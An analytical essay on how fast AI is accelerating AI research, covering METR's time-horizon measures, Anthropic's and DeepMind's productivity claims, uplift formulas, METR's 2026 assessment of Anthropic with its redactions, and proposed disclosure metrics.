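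Rein agrees that tests of software work overstate what AI can do elsewhere, but he argues that labs may be able to apply the same training methods to other work once they have a commercial reason to. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) provides some evidence that other abilities are improving in a similar way. Time horizons differed widely between areas such as self-driving and operating a computer, but most grew exponentially, as they did for software. However, the data were weaker than for software, and these tasks still had fairly clear measures of success.

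### No natural unit of capability

Whether a curve of AI capability bends upward can depend on the units, because there is no scale on which each unit means the same amount of progress. The 50% horizon rose from about 5 hours with Opus 4.5 to 12 hours with Opus 4.6. In hours, that step was larger than all earlier progress in AI combined, but it was only slightly more than one doubling.

Successive doublings of a model's time horizon may not be equal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long tasks take humans with how difficult they were for 26 AI models. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

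This could explain part of the acceleration in METR's data. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and nine months later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour. Models crossed the easy stretch just when progress seemed to speed up. But over the next nine months, well beyond that stretch, the horizon grew from 1 hour to 5.3 hours, doubling about every 3.7 months. The math index, which doesn't use human times, also accelerated. Both measures could still share a bias if the newer tests happen to favor reasoning models.

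Researchers can also measure progress in a unit that has meaning outside the test, such as dollars. METR did this in its nanoGPT trial, which compared AI agents with human researchers. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that people need about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Opus 4.8's gain of about 1.5% was therefore worth around $3,700 of human work. METR calls the human cost very uncertain, and the measure has so far covered only this competition.

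## What AI companies report about their own productivity

Outsiders mostly depend on what the labs publish about their own work to learn how much AI models help inside them. The best-known figure comes from Anthropic, which wrote in June 2026 that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as they did from 2021 to 2024. Merging means adding finished code to the company's shared codebase.

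### Eight times as much code

The amount of code per person at Anthropic was flat for the company's first four years. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code itself instead of only suggesting it. By the last quarter of that year it was 2.5 times the old level, and in the first quarter of 2026 it was 5.8 times. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025.

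Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would have done by hand. For example, in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic is unlikely to have assigned someone to spend four years on them, so counting them as four years of saved labor would exaggerate their value. Review has also become a new bottleneck, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

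### Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift

Kwa concluded from the eightfold rise that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. His central estimate was a factor of about 2.5.

He divides research into coding and everything else, such as thinking, writing and discussing results. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI doesn't help with the other half, and that a new line of code is as useful as an old one. He also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. In the simplest version, uplift is:

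U = M^β

M is the growth in code output, and β is the share of time spent coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is 0.5, uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

This version assumes that extra code can make up for other work to a moderate degree. Economists measure this with an elasticity of substitution, σ, as in Nordhaus's tests. The simple formula corresponds to a σ of 1. Kwa calculated what would have to be true at other values for code output to have risen eightfold:

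| σ | Code written per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times as much | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times as much | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 | 4.2 times as much | 95% | 3.07 |

When σ is low, more code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers move time from coding to the rest of their research. They merge eight times as much code in about a third of the hours, which requires AI to make coding 23 times as fast. When σ is high, code easily replaces other work, and researchers do almost nothing but code. Their coding hours nearly double, so AI needs to make each hour only 4.2 times as productive to reach the same eightfold increase. Uplift is about 3 in both cases.

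In the extreme case where research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, code output could at most double, because even if coding took no time, researchers would have only twice as many hours for everything else. An eightfold rise in code output rules out fixed proportions, provided the other assumptions hold.

Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than critical code. Uplift then fell to between 2.3 and 2.7.

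The result is much more sensitive to β, the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. Kwa kept β at 0.5 because that was roughly the median of what people he asked thought reasonable. In the simple formula, uplift is 1.9 if the share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%. Uplift is below 2 if the share was less than a third.

Averages can mislead here too. Suppose a tenth of contributors merge 50 times as much code as before and the rest merge 3.3 times as much. The average is still eightfold, but applying the formula to each group separately gives an average uplift of about 2.35.

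### Why colleagues disagree

Kwa notes that others at METR don't share his conclusion. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa drew too much from a single metric. AI might use 1.5 times as many lines for the same job, and half the code might have very little value. The eightfold rise would then shrink to about 2.7-fold, and the simple formula would give an uplift of only 1.6. Rush also finds it unclear whom the figure describes. Anthropic counts everyone who contributed code in the past twelve months, so the average could rise faster than researchers' output.

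Some evidence on wordiness comes from a METR trial in early 2025, in which ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines of code when they could use AI. If the true factor at Anthropic is 1.83, near the middle of that range, Kwa's uneven version gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08. He replies that AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and that later models don't seem much wordier, so most of the rise from 2.5 to 8 must have another explanation. But he allows that code could become more bloated once researchers stop reading it.

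The assumption about how researchers spend their time is harder to defend. People choose to produce the extra code, and Kwa infers from this that it is valuable. If they produce it because directing agents is fun, or because everyone around them is doing it, the amount of code is much weaker evidence about research. Kwa gives examples from METR itself, including a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another, which nobody would have written by hand.

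But AI may help with more than code. If it makes the other half of the work 1.3 times as productive, Kwa's simple estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22. Anthropic has tested whether its models can help choose the next step in an investigation. It asked several models what they would do at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The test is stronger evidence that the models' judgment is improving than that researchers can already delegate these decisions to them.

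### The fourfold claim

Labs can also ask their staff how much AI increases their output. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic called this estimate plausible but expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replied in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He complained that the company had not made clear what the number meant. A fourfold gain could mean at least three different things:

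- AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking.
- AI is as useful as having four times as many employees with the same mix of skills. This is worth much less than the first.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This includes tasks that people took on only because AI made them cheap.

Greenblatt's best guess for the first meaning was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, though he had low confidence in both. He thought well-informed Anthropic employees would also put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. If he became convinced it was 4, his median estimate of the time until AI can automate coding at a lab would fall from four years to about 1.3. He would rather have answers from employees who understand the different definitions than from a representative sample, and ideally an outside party would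 collect them.

Anthropic's earlier surveys were weaker still. In its February 2026 risk report, the company concluded, partly from a staff survey, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR reviewed the survey and found it little help in judging that risk, because it had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options, and poorly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

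METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests showed that Opus 4.6 could not do such research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

METR distrusts such surveys partly because of its own randomized trial, which ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks with AI took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

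That result applies to the tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial in August with 57 developers, including 10 from the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Even 38% less time would make a developer only 1.6 times as fast, far less than four times.

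But METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true gain was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some of the keenest users refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without. METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

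A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers withhold tasks that AI speeds up. In a hypothetical case, a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them, saving 25% overall. If the developer withholds four of those five, the trial includes only six tasks and the measured saving is about 8%.

Agents have also made it harder to measure how much time a developer spends on a task. The developer often works on something else while an agent runs, and it isn't obvious which task that time should count toward.

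METR could instead assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers could then no longer hold back selected tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. METR could also pay more for a shorter, more intensive trial, though the cost rises as the tools improve, because the group without AI needs ever more time for the same work. METR is also exploring whether automated analysis of agents' transcripts can replace trials. This wouldn't require volunteers to work without AI, but it would require an estimate of how long the work would have taken without it.

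### Speed and value

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. It asked separately how much faster AI made their work and how much more valuable it made what they produced. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on how the value question was worded.

Reported gains in speed and value can differ widely even if everyone answers accurately. Suppose a researcher uses AI to finish a normal 40-hour week of work in 30 hours, then spends the other 10 hours building data dashboards. The dashboards would have taken 80 hours by hand, but they are worth only as much to the project as 20 hours of normal work. All of the week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the researcher's speed has tripled. The value of the week's work has risen only from 40 hours' worth to 60, a factor of 1.5.

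The value figures may be too high as well. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample was also far from representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

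Respondents estimated their gain in value at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 for March 2027. METR's original trial, which was running in March 2025, measured a slowdown. The trial involved different people and tasks, but its result is another reason to suspect that the survey answers are too high.

Even if everyone overstates their gain by the same factor, the rise from 1.3 to 2 still means the benefit of AI grew by about half in a year. However, respondents gave both figures at the same time, so the rise depends on their memory of how useful AI used to be. METR wants to survey the same people again later. It recommends that labs ask about value instead of speed. It also recommends asking managers or staff who study productivity, because they may judge the gains more accurately than the people doing the work.

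### From uplift to the speed of progress

Even if Anthropic's researchers were four times as productive, its AI would not necessarily improve four times as fast. In the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, the report that accompanied the model, Anthropic wrote that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress, and that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. Greenblatt took this to mean a productivity gain of about 40-fold, which he thought was far too high. He estimated that about fivefold would be enough, while the model used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, required about eightfold as he understood it.

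Greenblatt's estimate has two steps. He assumes that research progress depends on both labor and computing for experiments:

research progress = labor^0.55 × computing^0.45

If employees become four times as productive but have the same chips, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. But he attributes only two-thirds of AI progress to research. The other third comes from larger training runs, which don't speed up when employees become more productive. Overall progress is then about 1.75 times as fast, and doubling its speed would require employees to be about 5.3 times as productive.

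A simpler power law makes it possible to compare all three claims:

S = U^k

In the formula S = U^k, S is the progress speed-up, U is uplift, and k determines how much of the uplift reaches overall progress. None of the three sources uses this formula, so the exponents and speed-ups below are an independent calculation. Each k is the value at which the stated uplift doubles the speed of progress (k = ln 2 / ln U).

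| Source of the claim | Uplift needed to double progress | k | Speed-up if uplift is 4 | Time for a former year's progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 5 | 0.43 | 1.8 | 6.6 months |
| AI Futures Project | 8 | 0.33 | 1.6 | 7.6 months |
| Anthropic, as Greenblatt reads it | 40 | 0.19 | 1.3 | 9.2 months |

The same answer from Anthropic's staff could therefore mean that the company's progress is nearly twice as fast or only about 30% faster. Uncertainty about uplift matters just as much. If uplift is 1.55, as Greenblatt guesses, instead of 4, even his own exponent gives a speed-up of only 1.2.

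Greenblatt's uncertainty about his formula spans almost the same range. He considers labor exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. A fourfold uplift makes overall progress about 1.3 times as fast at 0.3 and about 2.1 times as fast at 0.7. Even at 0.3, though, doubling the speed of progress would take an uplift of only about 21, so he has good reason to question the figure of 40. He acknowledges that Anthropic may have meant 40 on the scale of its own survey, which mostly captures impressions, in which case the number would be weak evidence about real labor productivity.

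Kwa used the first step of Greenblatt's calculation and concluded that an uplift of about 3.5 would double the pace of AI research. That figure is probably too low to compare with Anthropic's statement, which was about its overall pace. Kwa's uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, but overall progress, which also includes gains from larger training runs, is only about 1.5 times as fast.

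### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October 2026, Google DeepMind published a safety report on its new model, Gemini 4 Argon. The report assesses for the first time how far AI has automated machine-learning research within the company, according to Zvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*. The company found no significant speed-up of research as a whole. The evidence included a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists, according to the Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026).

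AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, close to Anthropic's figure of more than 80%. Labs can therefore use AI to write most of their code and still give very different accounts of how it affects their research. The share of code written by AI is also becoming less useful as a signal because it can't go much higher. Across Google, the share rose from 25% in 2024 to 50% in the fall of 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026).

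The share of code changes that staff hand over entirely to an agent has much more room to rise. At DeepMind it grew from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. The rest still needed a person's input, and people remained central to choosing research directions, designing experiments and diagnosing problems in training.

DeepMind also looked for a change in its capability trend, using an internal index of 92 tests. Gemini's score had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 1, about 30% faster than the earlier rate of 0.091. The difference was not statistically significant, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more investment and computing power. But about half a year is too short to detect a speed-up of that size reliably. With the three exponents above, a 1.3-fold speed-up corresponds to an uplift of between 1.8 and 4. The finding is good evidence against a dramatic acceleration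 at DeepMind, but AI could still have made researchers considerably more productive.

The company's leaders sounded more enthusiastic. In the same week, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was starting on the path to recursive self-improvement, with Gemini models helping to create the next version. Vihan Jain, who leads DeepMind's work on the subject, wrote that the process speeds up when a team improving the model asks for more use of Argon instead of more chips. On November 29, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

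These remarks don't necessarily contradict the report. Kavukcuoglu spoke six weeks after it and may have been using the term in its broadest sense. AI could also be contributing a lot while the pace stays steady, because it may be supplying the extra research input that a lab needs as ideas get harder to find.

### Incentives in both directions

AI companies have reasons to overstate their productivity gains. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell coding agents, so claiming that these agents multiply their own researchers' output is good advertising and may also attract investors and recruits. Employees who answer a survey may want to seem skilled at using AI.

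AI companies also have reasons to understate their productivity gains. Anthropic uses a doubling of its overall pace as a threshold in assessing the risks of automated research, so reporting a doubling would invite demands for stronger safeguards. A lab that reports a large acceleration may attract regulation and show competitors which investments are working.

The companies' public statements fit both sets of incentives. The low estimates come from safety documents, where a high estimate could have consequences, and the most enthusiastic claims come from essays and interviews. In April, Anthropic wrote in its system card that it was well short of doubling its pace. In June, it wrote in an essay that AI already made the company move much faster. Incentives may not explain all of this difference, since the first statement was about overall progress and the second was mostly about staff productivity.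 Companies probably also word safety documents more carefully.

Anthropic argued in the system card that even if AI caused the jump in Mythos Preview's scores, earlier models must have been responsible, so the jump would not show that Mythos itself speeds up AI development. Greenblatt found this argument especially unconvincing, because if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger one should cause more.

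Admissions that weaken a company's case deserve more weight. In an essay arguing that AI was accelerating its work, Anthropic acknowledged that the eightfold figure was too high. DeepMind disclosed a 30% faster trend in a report that rated the risk from such acceleration as low for now.

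## METR's investigation inside Anthropic in 2026

Outsiders can rarely check what companies report about their own pace, but in August 2026 Anthropic let METR look at its records. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

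### What METR could see

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms, chips and data. According to a list that Zvi reprints, it also gave them records of staff numbers, which employees had contributed which advances, and how much it spent on running AI agents.

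METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Two Anthropic researchers who specialize in measuring acceleration met with the team often. METR got most of what it asked for, although Anthropic refused a few requests as too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the team neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It therefore relied on Anthropic's test scores.

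In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and it could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on what was removed.

METR took no payment, but it received free access to Anthropic's models, which it used mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions.

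### How much steeper the scores became

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own capability index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The company made as much progress on these tests in a year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025, according to a passage quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

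The interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers the error in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The result also depends on how the index assumes task difficulty is distributed. If the hardest tasks are further apart in difficulty than it assumes, recent models have gained more points than it shows. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across versions of the analysis, most of which fit the data about equally well. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that almost all versions came out around two, so the lowest values are probably exceptions.

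When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 may be too low.

METR's overall judgment of "around twice" is separate from the 1.9. It also draws on internal data and interviews, and it applies only to well-specified tasks. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with the central estimate.

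METR had reason to expect a smaller acceleration than it found, because a large one would probably require a remarkable increase in research inputs other than computing power. This makes its conclusion somewhat more credible than if it had set out to confirm a takeoff.

### What the unreleased models added

Three unreleased Anthropic models mattered for the result. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR placed them on the same timeline as the released models by using the date each became available to most employees.

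Before these scores came out, outsiders could still read the record as one jump at Mythos Preview followed by the old speed. An invented example shows why later models help. Suppose scores used to rise 15 points a year:

| Points above the old trend | April 2026 | October 2026 | April 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed doubled in October 2025 | 7.5 | 15 | 22.5 |
| One jump of 6 points in April 2026, then the old speed | 6 | 6 | 6 |
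| The same jump, then 1.6 times the old speed | 6 | 10.5 | 15 |

In April the three cases look almost the same. By October the second case, a jump alone, is far below the first, so the unreleased models are strong evidence against it. The third case is much harder to exclude and may be what happened. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. The philosopher Toby Ord, cited by 80,000 Hours, allowed for a one-time gain from Mythos's larger training run and estimated the speed-up at about 1.4 times.

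Both alternatives still include an acceleration. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had left unredacted. He describes METR's reasoning fairly, but that doesn't help readers choose between 1.4 and 2 using the public evidence.

Some of the unreleased models were close to public ones. By dprkay's reading of the chart, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as two public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the new speed of about 29 points a year.

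But even a modest gap between internal and public models can distort the measured speed if the gap changes. Suppose a lab's rate of improvement rises from 15 to 29 points a year, while the delay between internal use and release grows from two months to four. Over that year the public sees only ten months of progress, or about 24 points, so the lab appears to have sped up 1.6-fold instead of 1.9-fold. A shrinking delay would make the speedup look larger than it was.

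### What outsiders knew before November

Anthropic had already published signs of the acceleration. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out about six weeks before Zvi wrote about METR's findings, put the speed-up at at least 1.5. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 raised this to 1.7. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher than the Haiku card's because it includes newer unreleased models.

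Each estimate used more data than the last, and the two earlier figures lie within METR's confidence interval, so the sequence doesn't mean that Anthropic sped up twice more in the fall. A careful reader of the system cards would have been only mildly surprised by the 1.9 figure.

Forecasters who worked from uplift had expected a smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026. *My picture of the present in AI*, published shortly before the Mythos announcement, estimated that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. If all research labor had become 1.6 times as productive, Greenblatt's formula would give a speed-up in overall progress of about 1.2.

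In the scenario *AI 2027*, a speed-up of the size METR found happens in early 2027, so by 80,000 Hours' comparison Anthropic may be a few months ahead of the scenario. Greenblatt said after the report that he had been seriously wrong, and that the report had moved him a long way toward expecting superintelligence within one to two years.

### Why METR thinks AI is the main cause

METR is most confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. It based this on Anthropic's training compute figures, which showed compute growing every year, as it had before October 2025. This doesn't fully answer Ord, since the compute used per model can rise in uneven steps even if average growth stays the same. Over several models, though, the steps should average out.

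The case that AI is causing the acceleration is less direct. METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but it calls this figure substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors played a large role at first, in late 2025. 80,000 Hours says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain how long it has lasted.

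The timing fits, since the scores began to rise faster around October 2025, when Claude became good enough to write code on its own for hours. Early in 2026, Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research work from start to finish, but by August it did about a quarter, with people supervising. METR reports that AI still can't make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". For now, AI mainly speeds up research by assisting people.

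One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up, according to Brinsa. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it came from AI.

The most striking figure comes from informal Slack polls in October, but it is also the weakest evidence. Employees, voting with emoji, estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double the estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The polls were hardly the improvement to staff surveys that METR (2026) had recommended to Anthropic in May.

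METR's other figures imply a much lower uplift. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then on the simplest reading AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, that requires an uplift of about 4.2. A real uplift of 12 would make overall progress nearly three times as fast, which is at the top of the range METR considers plausible. So the poll and the index are compatible only if employees greatly overestimate their gains or if research depends less on labor than Greenblatt assumes.

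### A delayed gain from reasoning models

A rival explanation does not depend on help from AI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist argues from the public ECI that the 2024 doubling in the field's rate of progress, when reasoning models appeared, actually took place at OpenAI. Anthropic's scores show no such change that year. They began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025, and this is visible in the public index without any unreleased models.

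The two companies have therefore each had one doubling, about a year apart. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to AI doing research, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's should be explained differently, since Anthropic could have begun large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI.

I find no public evidence that settles whether reasoning training or AI assistance explains Anthropic's speed-up. OpenAI's faster pace also lasted well beyond the first reasoning models, which weakens the claim that only AI can explain why Anthropic's speed-up has lasted. METR saw Anthropic's reinforcement learning data and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but readers can't see why. Both explanations could be true, with reasoning training responsible for much of the change in late 2025 and AI assistance for more of it since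 then. METR's own account is close to this.

The distinction matters more for the future than for the present, because the boost from reasoning training may fade, while AI assistance should grow as the models improve.

METR also says that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If its scores had risen 20 points a year then instead of about 15, the current rate of 29 points a year would be only 1.45 times as fast. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check whether Anthropic had merely been catching up with its competitors or was less tuned to the tests than they were. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result but was convinced by it, according to 80,000 Hours.

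### Easily checked tasks and possible limits

Like METR's time horizons, the AECI mostly covers tasks that are easy to check, and many of its tests are close to saturation. When Naam compared test trends with real work, he used little data from Anthropic because it had released less than OpenAI or Google, so his objection remains untested at the company where the speed-up seems clearest.

The error could also go the other way. METR noted that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. Scores on math tests, for instance, have hardly begun to rise faster, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

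Whether the acceleration continues depends on bottlenecks. METR looked for them in algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments, and data, and found no evidence of a significant one that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. The team changed its mind about several possible bottlenecks as it received more detailed information, and it says it is not confident in its current view. The finding is also about further progress, which could continue at today's speed without accelerating. METR sees a significant risk of still faster acceleration, but it published no forecast of one.

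### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders would most want these figures for the growth equation, because they would help separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing power and show whether returns to research were diminishing.

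METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. Even full disclosure might not have settled the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. But with full disclosure, other experts could have proposed their own interpretations, as Ord and dprkay did with the one chart they had.

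Anthropic said the redactions were meant to avoid helping other developers go faster. In his statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish added that speeding up other developers would worsen the risks METR worries about. He called the redactions a tradeoff and thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though the company was still assessing it.

The argument is convincing for descriptions of training methods. It is less convincing for summary figures, such as the yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency, because competitors would learn from them how fast Anthropic was improving but not what methods it was using. Anthropic might reply that competitors can work out which line of research is succeeding even from a summary.

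METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing between improving capabilities and working on safety, but Anthropic dropped this check before METR had reached a conclusion. The public therefore has no independent figure for that division.

### The August report and Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for acceleration. 80,000 Hours describes it as the point when AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development.

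Anthropic addressed this in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with an updated threshold. The report covered February to July. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently than before, partly because models had become too capable for its best tests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported at the time that Anthropic had publicly said AI made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

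Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version that METR read. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that it was plausible its overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The data are too noisy to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

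METR published its criticism alongside the main assessment, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold, which it calls an early warning. METR also found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

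By METR's numbers, Anthropic is at or near the threshold if all progress counts, since total progress is 1.9 or 2 times as fast as before. If only the part caused by AI counts, Anthropic is just below the threshold, because 80% of the increase from a doubling gives 1.8 times the old speed. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who had read both the assessment and the policy, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

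On November 10, five days after METR's report, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic could therefore accept METR's conclusion about the threshold without conceding that its own August report had been wrong about the models of that time.

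McCandlish had also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks, along with new safety and security measures. The filing made clear where Anthropic stood relative to its threshold, but according to 80,000 Hours, it did not specify what measures would follow and said only that the company was evaluating the implications.

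## Proposals to make companies disclose their pace

METR could study Anthropic only because the company invited it, and Anthropic then decided which findings the public could read. Regular disclosure would make outsiders depend less on such invitations. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) contains the most detailed plan. It proposes 14 metrics that track how much AI research is automated, how fast AI improves, and how well people still oversee the work.

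### What labs spend on research

One metric is the capital share, the percentage of a lab's research spending that goes to computing. As AI takes over work from people, spending should shift from salaries to computing. Companies already have the figures because they track research costs for budgets and taxes.

The capital share is easy to misread. Suppose a lab spends $6 billion a year on computing for research and $2 billion on everything else, mostly staff. Its capital share is 75%. If it spends another $2.4 billion on running research agents, the share rises to 81%. The share would also rise to 81% if chip rents went up by 40% and the lab changed nothing. Human researchers may become more valuable before AI fully replaces them, and if labs bid up their pay, the share could fall while AI does more of the work. A company that wanted a lower figure could also book some research computing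 as a cost of serving customers.

A breakdown of how each lab uses its computing power would help separate these cases. Chan and colleagues propose dividing the total among the stages of training, experiments, evaluation, the lab's own use of its models, and service to customers. If internal use grows much faster than customer use, agents are probably doing more of the research. Labs track these figures closely, but they are among the most sensitive on the list.

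Compute efficiency, a measure of algorithmic progress, comes closest to showing the pace itself, but it also depends on scale because some methods work better in larger training runs. In one comparison, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. A lab that trains bigger models can therefore report faster algorithmic progress without finding a new method. It could also choose to report the test on which its efficiency improved most.

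### Researchers' time and AI subversion

Chan and colleagues also suggest software that records how researchers spend their time, using AI to classify the activity on their screens. If researchers moved from writing code and running experiments to directing agents and checking their output, that would be strong evidence of automation. These records would be more objective than a staff survey, which METR found to be weak evidence at Anthropic.

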